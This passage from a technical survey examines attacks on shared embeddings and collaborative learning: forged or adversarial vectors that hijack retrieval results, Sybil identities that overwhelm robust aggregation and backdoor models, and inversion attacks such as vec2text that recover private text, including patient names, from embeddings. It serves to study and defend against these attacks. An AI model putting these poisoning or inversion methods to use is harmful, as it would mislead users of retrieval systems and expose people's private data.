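The index can instead compute each vector from the submitted text. The embedding model might then place the advertisement at (−1, 1), where it has a similarity of −0.32 to the asthma question and ranks last. Li and colleagues acknowledge that re-embedding a whole collection removes their false vectors, but consider it too resource-intensive to do often. Computing each vector once, when the entry arrives, would avoid repeating that work.

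*Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) shows why it is risky to keep a submitted vector whenever it is close enough to the recomputed one. The paper studies offline devices that receive text and vectors together in signed packages. A signature proves who sent a package, but not that its vectors match its text.

Suppose the right passage is 20° from a question and the next-best passage is 25° away. If the check tolerates an error of 6°, an attacker can turn the second passage's vector until it is 19° from the question and ranks first. An attacker can do this whenever the gap between the two passages, here 5°, is smaller than the tolerance.

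The table shows the share of questions that an attacker could take over in SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. It covers only questions for which the right passage originally ranked first. BGE-M3 and MiniLM are embedding models. In the last column, the attacker knows other questions about the same passage but not the exact wording of the user's question.

| Tolerated error | BGE-M3 | MiniLM | BGE-M3, wording unknown |
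|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04° | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 2.6° | 24.6% | 16.8% | 4.5% |
| 8.1° | 74.9% | 54.7% | 21.7% |
| 25.3° | 100% | 98.4% | 81.2% |

The smallest tolerance matches the rounding differences that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured between two types of processor. A check would need the largest tolerance to accept almost all honestly computed MiniLM vectors using fast, low-precision arithmetic. In a test on a Raspberry Pi, an attacker who stayed within 25.3° got a misleading note into the search results for 94% of questions, and the device's correct answers fell from 75% to 39%. With a tolerance of 2.6°, the note appeared for only 2% of questions.

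Many databases also compress their vectors, which can rotate an honest vector by tens of degrees. In one compressed index of 57,638 documents, all 60 altered vectors passed a check that allowed for this rotation, and the attacker's document ranked first for a quarter of the targeted questions. The verifier can prevent this by compressing the vector it recomputes and storing the result.

The simplest fix is to recompute the vector and discard the submitted one, which leaves no tolerance to exploit. A laptop's graphics processor embedded the 57,638 documents in 106 seconds with MiniLM, but took 462 seconds to embed 5,000 with the larger BGE-M3. At those rates, 138 million similar documents would take about three days with MiniLM and nearly five months with BGE-M3. Both authors work for a firm that develops commercial software in this area, but their argument for discarding submitted vectors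 follows from the geometry, not from their measurements.

Recomputation limits the attack but does not end it, because the attacker can still choose the text. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) describes attackers who append a chosen string of words to a passage so that its embedding ranks highly for a topic. In one example, such a string promotes the message "Voldemort was right all along!" in searches about Harry Potter. As with poisoned data, the attacker can reach only the vectors that some text produces. The added string may also look like nonsense to a reader, whereas an attacker who can submit a false vector directly can pair it with fluent text.

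Recomputing the vectors to check them also requires access to the content. A contributor that shares vectors instead of documents to keep its text private can't allow this check, and others may still be able to reconstruct the text from the vectors.

### Search without a central index

Peers can also search one another's collections directly. In Neague, Pires and colleagues' *ZeroRAG* (2026), each peer keeps its own documents and sends neighbours the embeddings of those it wants to advertise. A query goes to the peer whose advertised embeddings fit it best. That peer returns matching document embeddings and suggests other peers to ask. The asking peer then adds a link to whichever peer gave the best match.

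Neague and colleagues do not study Sybil attacks or peers that try to bias search results. Their design seems to make a false vector easier to construct than in a central index, because the queried peer receives the query's embedding before it answers. That peer could return a copy of the embedding as if it belonged to one of its own documents and get a perfect match. The asking peer would then also link to it, making it more likely to receive later queries.

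All peers in ZeroRAG use the same embedding model, so the asking peer could check an embedding by recomputing it after downloading the document. It would have to do this before adding the link. Even then, a false entry could displace an honest one from the list of documents to download.

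## How do fake identities multiply an attack, and what limits them?

Many of the defences described so far depend on counting contributors. A median needs an honest majority, SENTINEL needs one at every stage of the pipeline, and a limit on entries in a shared index applies per contributor. In an open system, one attacker may be able to register enough Sybil identities to defeat all of these defences.

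### From two attackers to six identities

In the earlier example, five honest contributors sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, two attackers each sent 9, and the median stayed at 1.0. Now suppose the two attackers are really false accounts run by one person, who keeps adding more.

| Identities sending 9 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.29 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.05 |
| 6 | 5.36 | 9 |

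The median barely changes until there are as many false identities as honest contributors. One more then lets the attacker decide the result. The false identities don't change the median's breakdown point, but they give the attacker a larger share of the inputs.

Extra identities also make an attack on a plain mean harder to notice. Against 19 honest contributors, an attacker with 19 identities can shift the mean by $d$ by adding $2d$ to each of their vectors, while an attacker with one identity would have to add $20d$ to a single vector. Overstating an example count can have the same effect. A system could prevent that by capping the number that any one account may claim, but the cap would not stop an attacker from using more accounts.

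An attacker needs even fewer identities to corrupt a class that few honest contributors hold. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed this in a system where contributors send model updates to a server. Each of ten honest contributors held images of a different MNIST digit, so only one had any 1s. The attacker's identities trained on 1s labelled as 7s. One such identity caused the shared model to classify 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two caused it to misclassify 96.2%. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

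The two identities were a small minority of the 12 contributors, but they outnumbered the only honest contributor that had 1s. Prototypes of a rare class are vulnerable in the same way.

### Why peers cannot simply count one another

The term "Sybil attack" comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), a short theoretical paper about peer-to-peer networks. Douceur considered a network with no central authority, whose members know one another only through messages. A peer can check whether two accounts belong to different parties by testing them itself or by relying on accounts it has already accepted. Douceur proved that both methods have severe limits.

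A direct test requires every account to do something that one party could not do for several accounts at once, such as solving a puzzle. In Douceur's puzzle, the tester picks a random number, and the account must find two more numbers so that putting all three through a hash function gives an output ending in a set number of zero bits. A hash function scrambles its input unpredictably, so the account can only find the numbers by trial and error, and each additional zero doubles the expected work. Checking the answer takes a single calculation.

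The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest device to pass. An attacker with $\rho$ times that device's resources can therefore pass it for $\lfloor\rho\rfloor$ identities at once. A server 500 times as fast as the slowest phone in a network could pose as 500 phones.

The tester must also test all accounts at the same time. Otherwise, even a slow attacker can use one machine to pass the test for any number of accounts, one after another. A storage test partly avoids this, because the tester can keep asking for pieces of the data it told each account to store, but this would take up most of every honest participant's storage.

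Relying on existing accounts to vouch for new ones creates a further problem. If a peer accepts any account that three accepted accounts vouch for, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.

An attacker that can pass only one test at a time can still exploit vouching if honest peers run their tests at different times. It divides the honest peers into groups just large enough to vouch for an identity and presents a different identity to each group in turn. If there are 100 honest peers and ten must vouch for each identity, the attacker gets ten identities. A network that can tolerate 30% false identities could then tolerate only 3% dishonest participants.

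Douceur concludes that a network without an authority would need participants with nearly identical resources and simultaneous tests across the whole system to limit fake identities. It would also have to accept a new identity only when the participants vouching for it outnumber the faulty ones. He considers these conditions unrealistic for large networks. In a small network where nobody has more than three times the resources of the weakest member, simultaneous tests could still hold each attacker to three identities.

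These proofs apply directly to peers with no server, whether they exchange files, model weights or embeddings. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* classified 90 papers and found no general solution. The most common proposal was still to test resources, despite Douceur's argument against it.

Some networks that appear to have no authority rely on one indirectly. Douceur's example is a storage system that derives a peer's identity partly from its internet address, and so depends on the organisations that allocate addresses. If they changed how they allocate them, the system's protection could weaken even though its software stayed the same.

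### The victim's neighbours matter more than the whole network

In a gossip network, an attacker needs influence in the right neighbourhoods. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, give a way to measure this. In their model, peers $i$ and $j$ weight each other's contributions by

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\max(d_i, d_j)}$$

where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their numbers of neighbours. A peer's direct exposure is the total weight that it gives to malicious neighbours.

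Suppose a victim has five honest neighbours, and each Sybil identity that connects to it has no more links than the victim. One identity would get 1/7 of the total weight, six would together get half, and ten would get 63%. These shares would be the same whether the rest of the network contained 50 honest peers or 50,000.

The formula also limits well-connected peers, because a peer's weight falls as it gains neighbours. An attacker that links one account to 50 such victims gets a weight of only 1/51 with each. It can avoid this limit by creating 50 Sybil accounts and linking each to a different victim, which gives every account a weight of 1/7.

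Malicious influence also travels beyond immediate neighbours. Gabrielli and Tolomei add up the exposure over $T$ rounds:

$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i\in H}\sum_{k\in B}(W^t)_{ik}$$

$H$ is the set of honest peers, $B$ the set of malicious ones and $W$ the matrix of weights. $(W^t)_{ik}$ is the weight that what peer $k$ sends has at peer $i$ after exactly $t$ exchanges. In experiments on six types of network, using this measure to choose which peers to corrupt strengthened both ordinary poisoning and backdoors. The chosen positions remained effective when honest peers used robust aggregation.

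Gabrielli and Tolomei assume that the attacker takes over existing peers in a fixed network and knows every connection between peers. A Sybil attacker may have more freedom, because it can add accounts next to a chosen victim if the network lets newcomers pick their neighbours. The experiments used model weights, so they do not show how much damage false prototypes would do.

### FoolsGold and contributors who agree too closely

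If an attacker can outnumber honest contributors, a defence can't rely on attackers being a minority. Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold on the assumption that identities working towards the same goal send more similar updates than honest contributors do. It runs on a server and needs no estimate of the number of attackers.

The server adds together all the updates that contributor $i$ has sent so far to form a history, then computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between each pair of histories. It can restrict the comparison to the features that matter most to the model's output, or give those features more weight. Let $v_i$ be contributor $i$'s highest similarity to anyone else. An honest contributor may happen to resemble a Sybil identity, so if $v_j$ is larger than $v_i$, the server multiplies $s_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. Each contributor then gets a score:

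$$a_i = 1 - \max_{j\neq i} s_{ij}$$

The server divides all scores by the largest one and turns each rescaled score into a weight:

$$\alpha_i = \ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i} + 0.5$$

It sets negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, so a contributor whose rescaled score is below about 0.38 has no influence, and one whose score is above about 0.62 keeps its full influence.

Suppose two Sybil identities have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.3 to an honest contributor. The adjustment reduces the honest contributor's similarity to 0.1, so it scores 0.9, while each Sybil scores 0.1. After rescaling, the scores are 1 and 0.11, and both Sybils lose all their influence.

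FoolsGold blocked an attack by 990 fake identities against ten honest contributors on MNIST while keeping accuracy high. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several of the submitted vectors, failed when fake identities made up more than a third of the contributors. When Fung and colleagues varied how much the contributors' data overlapped, the attack success rate against FoolsGold stayed below 1%. Most of these experiments compared only the current round's updates, without update histories or feature selection, which Fung and colleagues tested separately.

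FoolsGold detects attackers by their similarity to each other, so it misses an attacker who uses only one identity. In one test of FoolsGold combined with Multi-Krum, Multi-Krum removed a lone attacker and FoolsGold stopped five identities. On a set of network-intrusion records, FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest contributor that resembled the attacker. FoolsGold is also incompatible with secure aggregation, as are the robust averaging rules.

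Attackers can hide the similarity between their fake identities' updates by adding noise that cancels out in the sum. Instead of sending (1, 0) from each of two identities, an attacker can send (1, 3) from one and (1, −3) from the other. The sum is still (2, 0), but the cosine similarity drops from 1 to −0.8. This trick defeated FoolsGold on MNIST when it compared all features. It failed when FoolsGold compared only the most important features, fewer than 10% of the total, because the attackers had put their noise in features that hardly affect the model. Comparing only about 1% of features reduced accuracy because honest contributors also began to look alike.

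A patient attacker can wait to send false updates until its identities' histories are dissimilar enough. This takes more identities, because each one sends only noise part of the time. With a similarity limit of 0.01, the attacker needed at least ten identities for each honest contributor who opposed it.

### A test of FoolsGold in 2026

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* tested FoolsGold with a server and ten simulated hospitals. The hospitals trained a small network on 546,028 admissions to predict which patients would die in hospital. The table shows how well the model ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. There were ten Sybil identities, half of all participants, except in the cell marked with an asterisk, where there were five.

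| Rule | Identical random vectors | Random vectors with separate noise | Training on reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.500 | 0.792 | 0.186 |
| Krum | Below 0.5 | 0.897 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | 0.464* | 0.892 |

FoolsGold gave no weight to false identities that sent identical updates, even when they made up 60% of participants. But noise made the attacker's updates less alike than those of the honest hospitals, which shared a clinical signal. FoolsGold therefore reduced the hospitals' weights, and within 16 rounds the five false identities had all the influence.

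The test used a version of FoolsGold without the feature weighting that Fung and colleagues added to counter noise. The attackers also sent random vectors to ruin the model, whereas FoolsGold was designed to stop attacks on chosen classes. The result shows that honest contributors can be more alike than Sybil identities, but these differences leave open whether the full version would have failed.

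An attacker who knows which rule the server uses can adjust the noise to suit it. A small amount of noise left the median at 0.500 but did not defeat FoolsGold or Krum. A larger amount defeated FoolsGold but not Krum.

*Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) points out that ordinary data poisoning takes substantial resources in a large system, because its success depends on how many contributors the attacker controls. Where registration is free, the attacker can register Sybil identities as contributors and needs far fewer resources.

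### SybilWall, a version for peers

A peer may be connected to only one of an attacker's identities, so it has nothing to compare that identity with. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) addresses this by letting peers pass on what they know about others. Its method, SybilWall, adapts FoolsGold to networks without a server.

Each peer keeps and signs a history, which is the sum of all the models it has trained. In every round, it sends its neighbours this history and one from another peer. A neighbour can recover the latest model by subtracting the peer's previous history from the new one, so the peer does not have to send the model separately. The signatures prevent anyone from altering a history while passing it on.

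A peer chooses which history to forward at random, with a weight of

$$P(d) = \lambda e^{-\lambda d}$$

where $d$ is the number of steps that the history has already travelled. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, as in the experiments, each additional step cuts the weight by 55%. Nearby peers therefore learn about one another first. The recipient uses histories from distant peers only to look for suspicious similarity. It averages only its neighbours' models and its own, which it always trusts fully.

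Werthenbach and Pouwelse simulated 99 honest peers with up to eight neighbours each, on four image datasets. They measured an attack's strength by the number of links between Sybil identities and honest peers. With an average of four links per honest peer, most rules failed on a set of clothing images, while SybilWall and plain FoolsGold appeared unaffected. With one link per peer, SybilWall stopped an attack that swapped two labels. SybilWall was the only method consistently among the best, though it did not win every comparison.

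Adding links made the attack less successful because it gave honest peers a larger number of similar models to compare. An attacker who uses few identities therefore does better, and SybilWall cannot stop one who uses only a single identity. SybilWall only slowed backdoors, whose success rate kept rising over 1,450 rounds. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest ending training once accuracy levels off. Combining SybilWall with a median reduced attack success further but lowered accuracy.

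The method depends on several assumptions:

- Every peer has at least one honest neighbour.
- There is a limit on how many neighbours a peer can have.
- Each peer sends the same model to all its neighbours.
- The attacker lacks the computing power to train a separate model for each identity.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. An attacker with enough machines could give every identity a different training history, and adding noise to unimportant weights might achieve the same thing with less computation.

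Comparing updates instead of whole models would make that harder, but a peer cannot verify a neighbour's updates. An update is the difference between a model before and after training. With a server, everyone starts from the same model. In a peer network, each participant starts from its own average, so a Sybil identity could claim any starting point and make its update look unusual.

SybilWall comes from a master's thesis, and the evidence for it consists of its developers' own simulations of a network whose connections never changed.

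### Prototypes that are supposed to look alike

Both defences compare model weights or updates, and none of these experiments used prototypes. Applying the defences directly to prototypes would probably backfire, because training pulls every honest contributor's prototype for a class towards the same global prototype.

Suppose three honest clinics have prototypes of (4.2, 1.9), (3.9, 2.2) and (3.9, 1.9) for the same illness. Their cosine similarities are all above 0.99. If a single attacker submits (−2, 4), which is almost at a right angle to all three, FoolsGold's formula gives the clinics no weight and the attacker full weight, so the attacker would not need a second identity.

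A server could instead subtract the previous global prototype, say (4, 2), and compare the differences. The clinics' differences would be (0.2, −0.1), (−0.1, 0.2) and (−0.1, −0.1), which point in different directions. Identities that all submitted (−2, 4) would have identical differences, and FoolsGold would give them no weight. This is closer to how FoolsGold works with model updates, but attackers could still add noise to look different from one another.

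Without a server, there may be no common global prototype to subtract. Each peer could subtract its own instead, but a peer with unusual data could then mistake honest peers for Sybil identities. A peer with prototype (5, 3) would make this mistake with the three honest clinics, because they all differ from it in nearly the same direction, with similarities above 0.95. These examples follow from the formulas, and only an experiment could show how often such errors would occur with real embeddings.

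### Making each identity cost something

The remaining approach is to limit who can join, so that an attacker needs some resource to create each false identity. The five main methods require different resources.

| Method | What an extra identity costs | Who may be excluded | What a rich attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Computing time and electricity | Users of phones, sensors and other weak devices | Rent more machines |
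| Stake | A deposit of money or tokens | Contributors with little capital | Buy a larger stake |
| Social graph | A link to a real participant | People with no contacts in the network | Pay or deceive people to form links |
| Verified identity | A credential from an authority | Anonymous or unrecognised contributors | Bribe the issuer or buy credentialed organisations |
| Admission by members | Support from existing members | Newcomers whom nobody knows | Buy enough support for a few identities, which then admit others |

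In *Dancing in the Dark*, Fung, Grant and colleagues (2018) used proof of work in TorMentor, a system for training models among anonymous contributors. A contributor must solve a hash puzzle to join and another before each update. The repeated puzzles address part of the timing problem that Douceur identified, because an attacker has to keep solving puzzles for every identity it uses. TorMentor assumes that no attacker has more than half of the participants' total computing power.

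TorMentor also tests contributors' updates on validation data. Contributors whose updates make the model worse have to solve harder puzzles from then on. In a test on credit-card records with eight contributors, training recovered when half of them were poisoners. With 75% poisoners, the model lost much of its accuracy within 20 seconds, before the harder puzzles could slow the poisoners down.

These checks can also penalise honest contributors. In one test, contributors added strong noise to protect their privacy, and a strict threshold flagged all of them. The experiment varied the share of poisoners, so it does not show how many identities an attacker could create with a given amount of computing power. TorMentor also relies on a broker to coordinate training and on whoever defines the model to supply the validation data, so it is not a network of equal peers.

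Proof of stake replaces computing power with money. If each account's influence is proportional to its deposit, ten accounts with 10 tokens each have the same influence as one account with 100, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting a deposit. However, a wealthy attacker can gain influence without false identities by depositing more. A fixed deposit per account instead requires the same amount of money for every identity, but the attacker may later get all of it back. The threat of losing the deposit deters attackers only if the system can prove that a vector was false, and a false vector can look the same as one from honest but unusual data.

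Social-graph methods rely on trust being hard to obtain. An attacker can easily link a thousand false accounts to one another but may struggle to form links with real people. These methods work only if the links represent trust. In a gossip network, software may choose neighbours because they are nearby or have relevant data, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse assume that the attacker can connect to any honest peer. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh add that information about social connections may itself compromise privacy.

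Existing members can also decide whom to admit, but Douceur's argument about vouching applies here too. Requiring more members to vouch for each newcomer makes a takeover harder, but it also makes joining harder for honest people. Werthenbach and Pouwelse note that invitation-only systems tend to grow more slowly, which matters if the aim is training in the background on many people's devices.

### Checking identities with an authority

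Hospitals are easier to identify than anonymous internet users because public bodies already license them. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* describes a system in which such a body gives each hospital a signed credential. In each round, the hospital records a digital fingerprint of its update on a blockchain, which accepts entries only from accounts with a credential. The server averages only the updates that match these fingerprints.

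The system rejected all 15,785 attempts by uncredentialed identities to take part in training. Its accuracy score stayed at about 0.87 whether the identities sent random vectors, added noise or trained on reversed labels, even when they made up 60% of would-be participants. The stable score follows from the design, since the model never used their updates, so the test mainly confirmed that the software enforced the credential rule.

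Credentials didn't stop licensed hospitals from sending false updates. The score fell to 0.746 on average when the largest hospital trained on reversed labels, and to 0.411 when the two largest did. Replacing the mean with a median kept it at 0.893 or above in both cases. The median needs an honest majority, and the identity check prevents an attacker from using fake identities to outnumber the honest participants.

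The blockchain step added about 1% to training time on a local machine. At the prices assumed in the paper, each round for ten hospitals would cost about $28 on the main Ethereum network, or $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Rejected attempts cost the attacker nothing, so fees would not deter someone from flooding the system with requests.

These tests relied on a trusted server to combine the updates. Without one, each peer could check its neighbours' credentials, because this requires only the issuer's public key, but the network would still depend on an authority to issue the credentials. An identity check also would not stop a credentialed attacker from choosing its neighbours or sending different vectors to different neighbours.

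### When the network pays for contributions

Some open networks, such as Bittensor, pay contributors in cryptocurrency, which can give participants a financial reason to register several identities even if they don't want to damage a model. Suppose a network divides 100 tokens equally among 20 contributors in each round, so each gets 5. If one contributor adds four false identities and sends the same vector from all five accounts, it receives five of the 24 shares, or about 20.8 tokens.

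A one-off registration fee of 50 tokens would not prevent this for long, because each account would earn it back in 12 rounds. Honest newcomers would also have to pay the fee before earning anything. Paying according to the quality of a contribution removes the direct reward for running many accounts, but it requires a reliable way to judge vectors and recognise copies.

This calculation is hypothetical, and real networks may use quite different payment rules. Researchers staged all the attacks on FoolsGold, SybilWall, TorMentor and the hospital system, so these attacks cannot show how often people create false identities for money or how much they spend on them. Measuring that would require registration and payment records from a working network, and a way to tell which accounts have the same owner.

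## How much private data can be recovered from an embedding?

Embedding inversion requires only a copy of the vectors that others send, so the attacker doesn't need to submit false ones. In the toy model from the beginning, an attacker who knew the first layer could calculate the patient's measurements. Attackers can't solve a real encoder (the network that computes embeddings) this directly, so they search for an input that produces the same vector. The strongest results so far are for text.

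### Guess, embed, compare, correct

If $\phi$ is the encoder and $e$ the embedding that the attacker holds, the attacker wants the text whose own embedding points most nearly in the same direction:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x}\, \cos\big(\phi(x),\, e\big)$$

Trying every text is impossible. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words and fragments of words), there are more than $10^{143}$ texts of 32 tokens.

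*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced vec2text, which uses two trained language models to narrow the search for the original text. The first model turns the target embedding into a rough guess at the text. The attacker embeds this guess, then gives the second model the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. The second model writes a corrected guess, and the attacker repeats the correction step with it.

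Suppose the target embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and the first guess, "the patient has diabetes", has the embedding (1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.6 and the difference is (−0.4, 0.8). If the second model has learned that this direction is associated with breathing problems, it might write "the patient has asthma", with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and a similarity of 0.96. A few more corrections might find the exact wording. The attacker can recognise the exact wording when its embedding matches the target, because two different texts almost never have the same embedding.

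The table shows how often vec2text recovered a text exactly. GTR-base is an openly available encoder, and ada-002 was a commercial one from OpenAI. In the last column, the attacker followed several candidate texts at once and kept those closest to the target.

| Encoder and text length | First guess | 1 correction | 50 corrections | 50 corrections, several candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 0% | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
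| ada-002, about 32 tokens | 0% | 5.2% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| ada-002, about 81 tokens | 0.6% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

The commonly quoted 92% is the result for short passages and the open encoder. These passages came from the same collections as the training texts. Vec2text exactly recovered 66% of Quora questions, which average 16 tokens and were not used in training. *ctELM* (Ondov, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later reproduction, apparently *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), confirmed the main findings.

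These experiments attacked single vectors and did not involve collaborative learning. Their results still apply when peers share vectors without a server, because the attack needs only a vector and access to the encoder. In ZeroRAG, the peer-to-peer search system described earlier, every neighbour has both.

### Recovering a name without recovering the sentence

A reconstruction can expose someone even when it doesn't match the original text exactly. Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on 32-token excerpts from hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones. Vec2text reproduced only 26% of the excerpts exactly but recovered 89% of the full names. In one inexact reconstruction, the surname Arntson became "Arpson", but the text still showed that the patient was an infant on a breathing tube. Specialised terms such as "hypoxic" were the hardest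 to recover.

Learning an attribute of a text is even easier, because the attacker does not have to reconstruct any words. Encoders place texts with similar meanings close together, so an attacker who wants to know whether a note concerns diabetes can compare its embedding with those of notes known to concern diabetes.

In a membership attack, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether it is in someone's data. If the data owner shares individual embeddings, an attacker with the encoder can embed the record and look for a match.

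### What the attacker needs

Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, compare what different inversion attacks require. The table covers five of them.

| Attack | Can query the encoder | Other data about the victim's encoder | Trains a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text | Yes | Many text-vector pairs | Yes |
| TEIA | No | A small leaked set of pairs | Yes |
| ZSinvert | Yes | None | No |
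| ALGEN | Yes | A few leaked vectors | Yes |
| Zero2Text | Yes | None | No |

If anyone can query an encoder, collecting the large number of pairs is inexpensive. Morris and colleagues calculate that embedding five million 70-token documents cost $35 at 2023 prices.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes ZSinvert, a method that inverts embeddings without training a model for each encoder. An existing language model writes a rough candidate text, then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects it, and the method keeps the versions whose embeddings are closest to the target. The paper claims that this recovers the key meaning of a text, which is a weaker result than recovering its exact words.

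An attacker who cannot query the encoder can train an imitation of it on leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, as *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) proposes. The results were much poorer than those of attacks that query the encoder. For ada-002 embeddings of one set of texts, Raelijohn and colleagues quote a score of 0.22, where 1 means that the reconstruction has the same words as the original in the same order.

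None of the attacks compared works from vectors alone, though this doesn't prove that such an attack is impossible. An attacker who starts with only vectors may also be able to narrow down the encoder from their length, since GTR-base produces 768 numbers, mistral-embed 1,024 and ada-002 1,536. An attacker who identifies the encoder can then query it if it is public.

Raelijohn and colleagues also show how to identify the encoder behind a search system that reveals no vectors. The attacker sends a query and compares the documents the system returns with those each candidate encoder would retrieve from the same collection. If the system returns documents 1, 2 and 3 while a candidate retrieves 1, 2 and 4, the attacker rules that candidate out. Strings of random letters and instructions such as "Short answer only" can help distinguish the candidates. The method assumes that the documents are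 public and that the right encoder is among the candidates.

### Mapping one embedding space onto another

Vec2text needs newly trained models for every encoder. *ALGEN* (2025) avoids this by dividing the work. The attacker trains one model, on public texts, to turn embeddings from its own encoder back into text. For each victim, it then only has to find a matrix $W$ that converts the victim's vectors into its own kind. If $v_i$ is the victim's vector for text $i$ and $a_i$ is the attacker's vector for the same text, the attacker chooses the matrix that minimises

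$$\sum_i \lVert W v_i - a_i \rVert^2$$

Suppose the victim's encoder gives (1, 0) and (0, 2) for two texts, and the attacker's gives (0, 1) and (2, 0) for the same texts. The matrix that maps the victim's vectors to the attacker's swaps the two numbers, so the attacker can convert a stolen vector (1, 3) into (3, 1) and decode it. In an earlier example, the same swap caused a median to discard two honest contributors, but it does not protect against inversion.

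Two pairs are enough here because the vectors have only two numbers. For vectors of 1,536 numbers, the attacker would need 1,536 pairs to determine the matrix completely, and with fewer the map is partly a guess. *ALGEN* nevertheless claims success with few leaked samples. It reports that an attack from 2023 needs 100,000 samples and that vec2text needs 1 to 5 million.

Zero2Text, from 2026, needs no leaked samples and no trained inverter. As Raelijohn and colleagues describe it, an existing language model proposes sentences, and the attacker embeds them with its own encoder. It uses a map in the opposite direction to predict what the victim's encoder would produce, and keeps the sentences whose predicted vectors are closest to the target. To fit the map, it minimises

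$$\sum_i \lVert W a_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the numbers in $W$ small, which prevents extreme predictions when there are few pairs. The attacker gets pairs by querying the victim's encoder during the attack and updates the map as they arrive. Zero2Text therefore reduces what the attacker needs beforehand, but it would not work against an encoder that the attacker cannot query.

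These methods weaken one argument for the safety of prototypes. Tan and colleagues claimed that an attacker without access to the other participants' models could not reconstruct their data. But a malicious participant in their system has its own prototype for each class, and if it can see a neighbour's prototypes, it can match the two sets by class to get rough pairs. Ten classes would give only ten pairs for aligning embeddings of 50 numbers, but training also pulls the two embedding spaces together, which could make alignment easier. An attack on prototypes might therefore be possible, though neither *ALGEN* nor Zero2Text demonstrates one.

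### Commercial encoders in 2026

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text on two commercial encoders and on GTR-base. They tested 800 texts in each of five categories, each text 60 to 80 characters long, or roughly a dozen words. The table shows the share of texts that vec2text recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

| Category | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
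|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts were questions and requests that people might type into a chatbot, not patient records. Elaasar and Lopes picked them from a general collection using keywords such as "doctor" and "vaccine". Many may begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can guess easily. The study didn't test the attack without the embedding, so we can't tell how much of the 47.4% came from such guesses. The result is therefore weak evidence that medical text is easier to recover than other text.

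A more persistent attacker would probably recover more. The attack made at most five corrections and followed one candidate at a time, whereas Morris and colleagues found that following several candidates multiplied exact recovery by two to six. This may be one reason the figure for GTR-base was only 15% here but 92% in their tests, though the texts and the training also differed. The table does not reliably rank the encoders by safety, because each figure comes from a single training run and another attack might produce a different order.

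Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often names, numbers or other sensitive details survived in the inexact reconstructions. Training the attack on text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which many companies and universities could afford.

### Longer texts

For ada-002, the exact recovery rate falls from 60.9% at 32 tokens to 8.0% at 81 tokens. An embedding has the same number of coordinates however long the text is, so the coordinates must encode more detail when the text is longer. On collections whose texts averaged 125 to 128 tokens, vec2text's word-overlap score was between 51 and 65 out of 100.

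The general meaning is easier to recover. Ondov and colleagues trained a language model to generate text from embeddings of clinical-trial abstracts, which average 304 tokens. The embeddings of its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of up to 0.87 to the originals, compared with 0.70 for the published version of vec2text. Similarity can be high even when the details are wrong. In the hospital notes, vec2text's uncorrected first guesses had an average similarity of 0.78 but contained only 11% of the full names. The two studies used different encoders, so their similarity scores are not strictly comparable.

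Splitting a document before embedding it removes much of the protection that its length provides. When Ondov and colleagues embedded each section of an abstract separately, the published vec2text's score rose from 0.70 to 0.82. Search systems often split documents into short passages before embedding them. A peer that shares these embeddings gives an attacker many short texts to recover instead of one long one.

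### What averaging hides

A prototype is harder to invert than a single embedding because many different sets of embeddings have the same average. The prototype (3, 1) could be the average of (2, 1) and (4, 1), or of (0, −1) and (6, 3). An attacker who inverts (3, 1) perfectly gets an input that is typical of the class but may not resemble any of the real inputs.

A prototype made from a single example hides nothing, and a recipient may also be able to isolate one example from two larger averages. Suppose a clinic reports the prototype (3, 1) for ten patients and later (3.2, 1.1) for eleven. If its encoder has not changed, the new patient's embedding is

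$$11 \times (3.2,\, 1.1) - 10 \times (3,\, 1) = (5.2,\, 2.1)$$

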